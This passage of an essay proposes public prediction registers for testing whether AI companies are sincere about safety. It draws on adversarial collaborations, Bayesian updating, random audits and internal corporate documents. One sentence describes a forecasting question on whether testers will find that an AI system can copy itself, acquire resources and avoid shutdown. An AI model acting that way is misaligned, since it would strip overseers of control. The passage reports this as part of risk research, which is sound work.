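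Even a sincere company has only a 20% chance of a delay each year, so the three required delays would take 15 years on average. The years without a delay would count slightly against the company. The expected change in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which accounts for years with and without a delay, suggests that entry 5 alone would need about 25 years to bring the defender and the critic within ten points of each other.

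All five entries together would take about seven years if the company is sincere, and about ten if it is safety-washing. Those estimates assume independent results and constant probabilities from year to year, although the company's leaders and their motives could change in that time. Registering more entries would help more than waiting. Three more predictions as informative as the one about adverse findings, and independent of it and of each other, would cut the seven years to between two and three.

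## What happens when the results come in

The seven-year estimate assumes that the defender and the critic will change their minds as much as their own published likelihoods require. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean.

### The fifteen-point effect

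*Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes his first attempt at such a collaboration, about 40 years earlier. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit". He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and he lost.

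His explanation doesn't require dishonesty. Before the experiment, people reason forward from their theory and struggle to think of the extra assumption that would reconcile it with an unwelcome result, so they provisionally concede that the result would refute it. Once they know the result, they can work backward to the assumption, which is much easier. Similarly, if a critic predicts that a company will never delay a model and the company then delays one, the critic will think of more reasons why the delay doesn't count than they would have beforehand.

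All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations produced messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides. He came to think this was good, because researchers working alone tend to choose experiments that favour their theory, while an opponent looks for its weaknesses. He published rules for such projects with Ralph Hertwig, an opponent, and Barbara Mellers, their arbiter. Under these rules, an arbiter keeps the records, both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. A register could adopt this last rule. A critic whose prediction failed would turn any new excuse into a follow-up prediction, and the judges would still score the original.

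### A test of two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far is Cogitate, which compared two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, broadcasts it across the brain. The broadcast starts with a burst of activity called ignition.

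*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 256 people, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while scanners or implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity. Supporters of both theories helped to design the experiment and registered their predictions, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

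| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Best at the back of the brain, with no gain from adding the prefrontal cortex | Found | In the prefrontal cortex too | Found for the type of picture, mostly not for which way it faced |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Found, except that the signal for which way a face pointed soon faded | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Only the first burst |
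| Which areas are active in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Not found | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces and objects, briefly | Not found with the registered measure, found with one added later |

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts at the predicted times. Ferrante and colleagues thought an equipment fault was unlikely, because they found the pattern in visual areas using the same method.

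IIT's defenders, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, partly blamed sparse recording for the absence of the result they had predicted. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the areas might synchronize at lower frequencies than predicted. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed GNWT, answered that participants had probably stopped thinking about each picture before it vanished, so they never became conscious of its disappearance. Yet the design both camps had approved assumed that people were conscious of each picture for as long as it was on the screen.

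Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take contrary results seriously. He was mostly right, although Dehaene called the missing burst a challenge and IIT's defenders accepted that their prediction might be wrong about the frequency. Dehaene (2026) still listed ignition as a key prediction of his theory in a February lecture, which is defensible because the first burst did appear.

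The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who had reviewed the paper unfavourably, told Zimmer (2025) that the challenges did not seem to have "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, was more positive, saying the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". A register of predictions about AI companies could also aim to change other people's minds, informing engineers deciding where to work, journalists and legislators, even if it might never persuade Anthropic's strongest critics.

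Even a well-run test may fail to distinguish between the theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that other theories of consciousness share some of the predictions that Cogitate tested. The result of a shared prediction counts for or against every theory that made it, so it doesn't help us choose between them. The example register for 2027 has the same weakness if the year is uneventful.

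People find it easier to concede a dated bet than a theory. In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, as Nautilus recounts, but kept defending integrated information theory. Critics and defenders of AI companies could likewise agree to publicly concede individual predictions they get wrong, which would be easier than giving up their opinion of a company.

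Later projects have adopted stricter rules. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, and fixes the thresholds for evidence beforehand. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another consortium's plan to combine the results of its experiments by Bayesian model comparison, using predictions that each theory's leaders have registered.

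Disputes about motives may be harder to settle than either of these, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a company. McQueen (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, proposes a five-step template for disagreements that no experiment can decide. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which tried the template on a question in the foundations of physics, warns that without an experiment "it can be much harder to pry a theorist from their theory".

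### People worried and unworried about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a dispute about AI (Rosenberg 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change those estimates.

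| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate may not have caused even this small movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock.

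One of the best short-term questions was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI could cause severe harm. The groups were much closer on the chance of such harm over the next thousand years, which the worried participants put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

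The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived. Critics of AI companies may be thinking of oil and tobacco firms, while defenders may be thinking of the people they know at Anthropic or OpenAI. A year of results is unlikely to change either comparison. But both groups in the study said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, so a respected critic who concedes that an entry went against them might persuade other critics more than the entry itself does.

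A later check on the same institute's earlier tournament showed that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. This should count somewhat against the sceptics, but fast progress is not in itself a catastrophe. Unless forecasters have said in advance how much such an error should change their estimates for 2100, they can say afterwards that it makes no difference.

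### Moving apart on the same evidence

New evidence can even widen a disagreement. In the earlier example, a company withheld a model, and a critic saw hype where a defender saw care. Suppose a company twice withholds a model it calls too dangerous to release, and both people consider only two explanations, sincerity and safety-washing.

| | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding the model back if the company is sincere | 60% | 20% |
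| Chance if it is safety-washing | 20% | 50% |
| Confidence that it is sincere, beforehand | 60% | 40% |
| After it holds back one model | 82% | 21% |
| After it holds back a second | 93% | 10% |
| If it releases the first model at once instead | 43% | 52% |

The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 61 and then to 83, although both people apply Bayes' rule correctly. The last row shows why they should publish their likelihoods beforehand. A critic who counts holding a model back as evidence of hype must become more confident in the company's sincerity if it releases the model at once. Few critics would accept that, and the rest must change their likelihoods before the list closes.

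If the critic does accept it, the two can at least argue about the smaller question of how much a company gains by holding back a model. Sales figures and press coverage from earlier cases could help answer it.

### Ways out of a failed prediction

A prediction relies on the hypothesis and on other beliefs, called auxiliary assumptions, so when it fails, any of them may be wrong. In the 1840s Uranus was not where astronomers expected it to be based on Newton's theory. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one must be. Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with his theory of gravity.

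Both excuses were legitimate because they gave astronomers a specific place to look. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held, roughly, that a revised theory makes progress if it successfully predicts something new, and degenerates if the revision only protects it from failed predictions. Dehaene's reply to Cogitate could pass this test because he proposed a new experiment, which should hold people's attention by making an object disappear behind a screen.

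When a prediction fails, how much to blame each assumption behind it depends on how confident the forecaster was in that assumption beforehand. Suppose two critics predict that a company will release a model early. Both believe that the company is racing and that the government won't interfere, and they treat these beliefs as independent. An early release is certain if both beliefs are true and has a 20% chance otherwise. The company doesn't release the model early.

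| | Racing, before | Racing, after | No interference, before | No interference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 70% | 19% | 90% | 73% |
| Second critic | 95% | 88% | 60% | 7% |

The second critic can reasonably blame the government and still believe the company is racing, but only if the 60% was in the register. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the doubt was real or invented after the result. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024), a guide for scientists, says one advantage of these projects is that each side has to state such assumptions openly. The critic should also look for evidence of interference, such as a letter from the Commerce Department.

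Critics and defenders can also redefine the hypothesis. Someone who predicted that a captured company would fight outside audits might say, after the company supports them, that "capture" really meant winning government contracts. People can use a result to form a better hypothesis, as long as they follow the rule for amended entries and leave the old one recorded as a failure. Defenders must do the same if they change "constrained by competition" to "constrained by investors" in a year when the company had no close rival.

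Disputing the judge is fair if the judge broke the written rules, relied on a false statement or hid a conflict of interest. IIT's defenders made this kind of complaint when they objected that the consortium had relaxed its registered rule for choosing electrodes. The consortium acknowledged the change and reported similar results when it used only electrodes that responded to the pictures, which answers part of the complaint. It is not fair to accept a judge in advance and then claim, once the results are in, that the judge was always biased. Anyone who objects to the rules themselves should propose different ones for the next list.

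### Companies that read the register

A company can read the entries too, and may change its behaviour because of them. In the example register, a company has a 30% chance of publishing its auditor's adverse findings if it is sincere and a 5% chance if it is safety-washing, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose the register attracts so much attention that these chances rise to 40% and 25%. The ratio falls to 1.6, so publication becomes much weaker evidence of sincerity. But if half of all companies are sincere and half are safety-washing, the share that publish adverse findings rises from 17.5% to 32.5%, and the public learns about more dangers.

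A company can also fake the improvement. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI company could similarly give outside testers generous access to the one model named in a register and rush the next. This is more deceptive than writing a policy to match a scorecard, because the company would change its conduct only where outsiders were checking.

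Real improvement and evasion can happen together. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages knew that government auditors would definitely check their project, while the others faced the usual 4% chance. Olken's engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate what each road should have cost. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but officials in those villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

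Forecasters could keep some entries secret so that companies can't prepare for them. They could give a sealed list of these entries to a trusted outsider and announce only how many it contains, which would stop the forecasters from revealing only their successes. But secret entries give the company no chance to object to unfair wording, and a leak becomes more likely as more people supply probabilities. Secrecy is easiest to defend when the entry concerns a promise the company has already made in public, because the company knows what it is supposed to do.

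Random audits preserve more of the public benefit. The register could list 60 promises openly, and a public lottery after the deadline could choose 12 for the judges to investigate in depth. If a company had acted only for show on ten of the 60, it could expect the lottery to choose only two of those ten. The audits work only if the judges can see inside the company. Amodei has offered to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which could make such audits possible at Anthropic if the evaluators chose the dates and the files.

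The forecasters could also keep all the entries sealed until after the deadline. This protects the test best but has the most serious drawbacks, because a company that might have improved under public pressure never faces it, and legislators may vote before they see the results. Most entries should therefore be public from the start, with a small sealed group for comparison. If companies do much better on the public entries than on similar sealed ones, the difference is an estimate of how much they change their behavior because the predictions are public.

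### Internal documents

To establish corporate motives, historians and courts have usually relied instead on what executives wrote when they didn't expect outsiders to see it. In 1954 American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, one of the largest tobacco companies, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

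Within weeks newspapers were reporting on files that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson. A 1998 settlement with the state of Minnesota forced the industry to make millions more pages public, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The memos could show that some executives knew their public statements were false, which no record of the companies' conduct could show. But Kessler's ruling came 52 years after the promise, too late for most of the smokers who had believed it.

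*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares all the known projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government projections. Meanwhile, the company's leaders stressed in public how uncertain the science was, and in 1999 its chief executive dismissed such projections as based on unproven models or speculation.

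Scoring ExxonMobil's projections was much like scoring predictions registered in advance, because they were dated and the company's scientists could not have known the outcome. The study is strong evidence of what those scientists knew. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because they had published some of the work in journals, and weaker evidence of motive, because executives might not have trusted their findings. ExxonMobil denies misleading people. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved that the company deceived investors about the costs of climate regulation.

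Outsiders have seen far fewer documents from AI companies, but some are informative. In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, told Elon Musk and others that the company could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed. The email also shows that OpenAI's openness, which the company presented as a principle, had a practical use.

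In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, and OpenAI dropped the terms, but the episode is still better evidence of how the company treated critics than its written policy was.

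Some employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. If the employees were right, the company fixed the release date first and fitted the tests around it, as the racing and safety-washing explanations predict.

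Anthropic's documents have embarrassed it too. In a 2025 copyright case, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books, and he quoted Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". That shows the company was willing to cut corners on copyright to move faster, though nobody's life was at risk.

A verdict may not reveal motive. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A lawsuit can fail for reasons unrelated to the defendants' intentions, such as the plaintiff waiting too long to sue. The emails and testimony that the case made public are better evidence of those intentions than the verdict.

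People can also quote documents selectively. Suppose that in a sincere company one message in 50,000 sounds damning out of context. A lawyer who reads 100,000 messages then has about an 86% chance of finding at least one. Even if an insincere company would certainly have such a message, finding one gives a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2 in favor of insincerity. The whole thread is better evidence than the single message, and a decision that followed from the thread is stronger evidence than either.

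Companies also react to the risk that outsiders will read their messages. In an antitrust case that Google lost in 2024, the judge wrote that the company had trained employees to avoid certain words and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours. Careful wording doesn't prove guilt, since lawyers give honest clients the same advice. But internal messages will become less candid as courts publish them more often.

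After a court orders a company to release files, but before anyone outside has read them, forecasters can register predictions about what the files will show. These predictions can be public without spoiling the test, because the company can no longer change the conduct that the files describe. For example, a critic and a defender of the company could each give a probability that the files will show managers overruling the safety staff in at least half of the cases where the staff recommended a delay. They would have to count every such case in the files, so neither could win by finding one memorable email.
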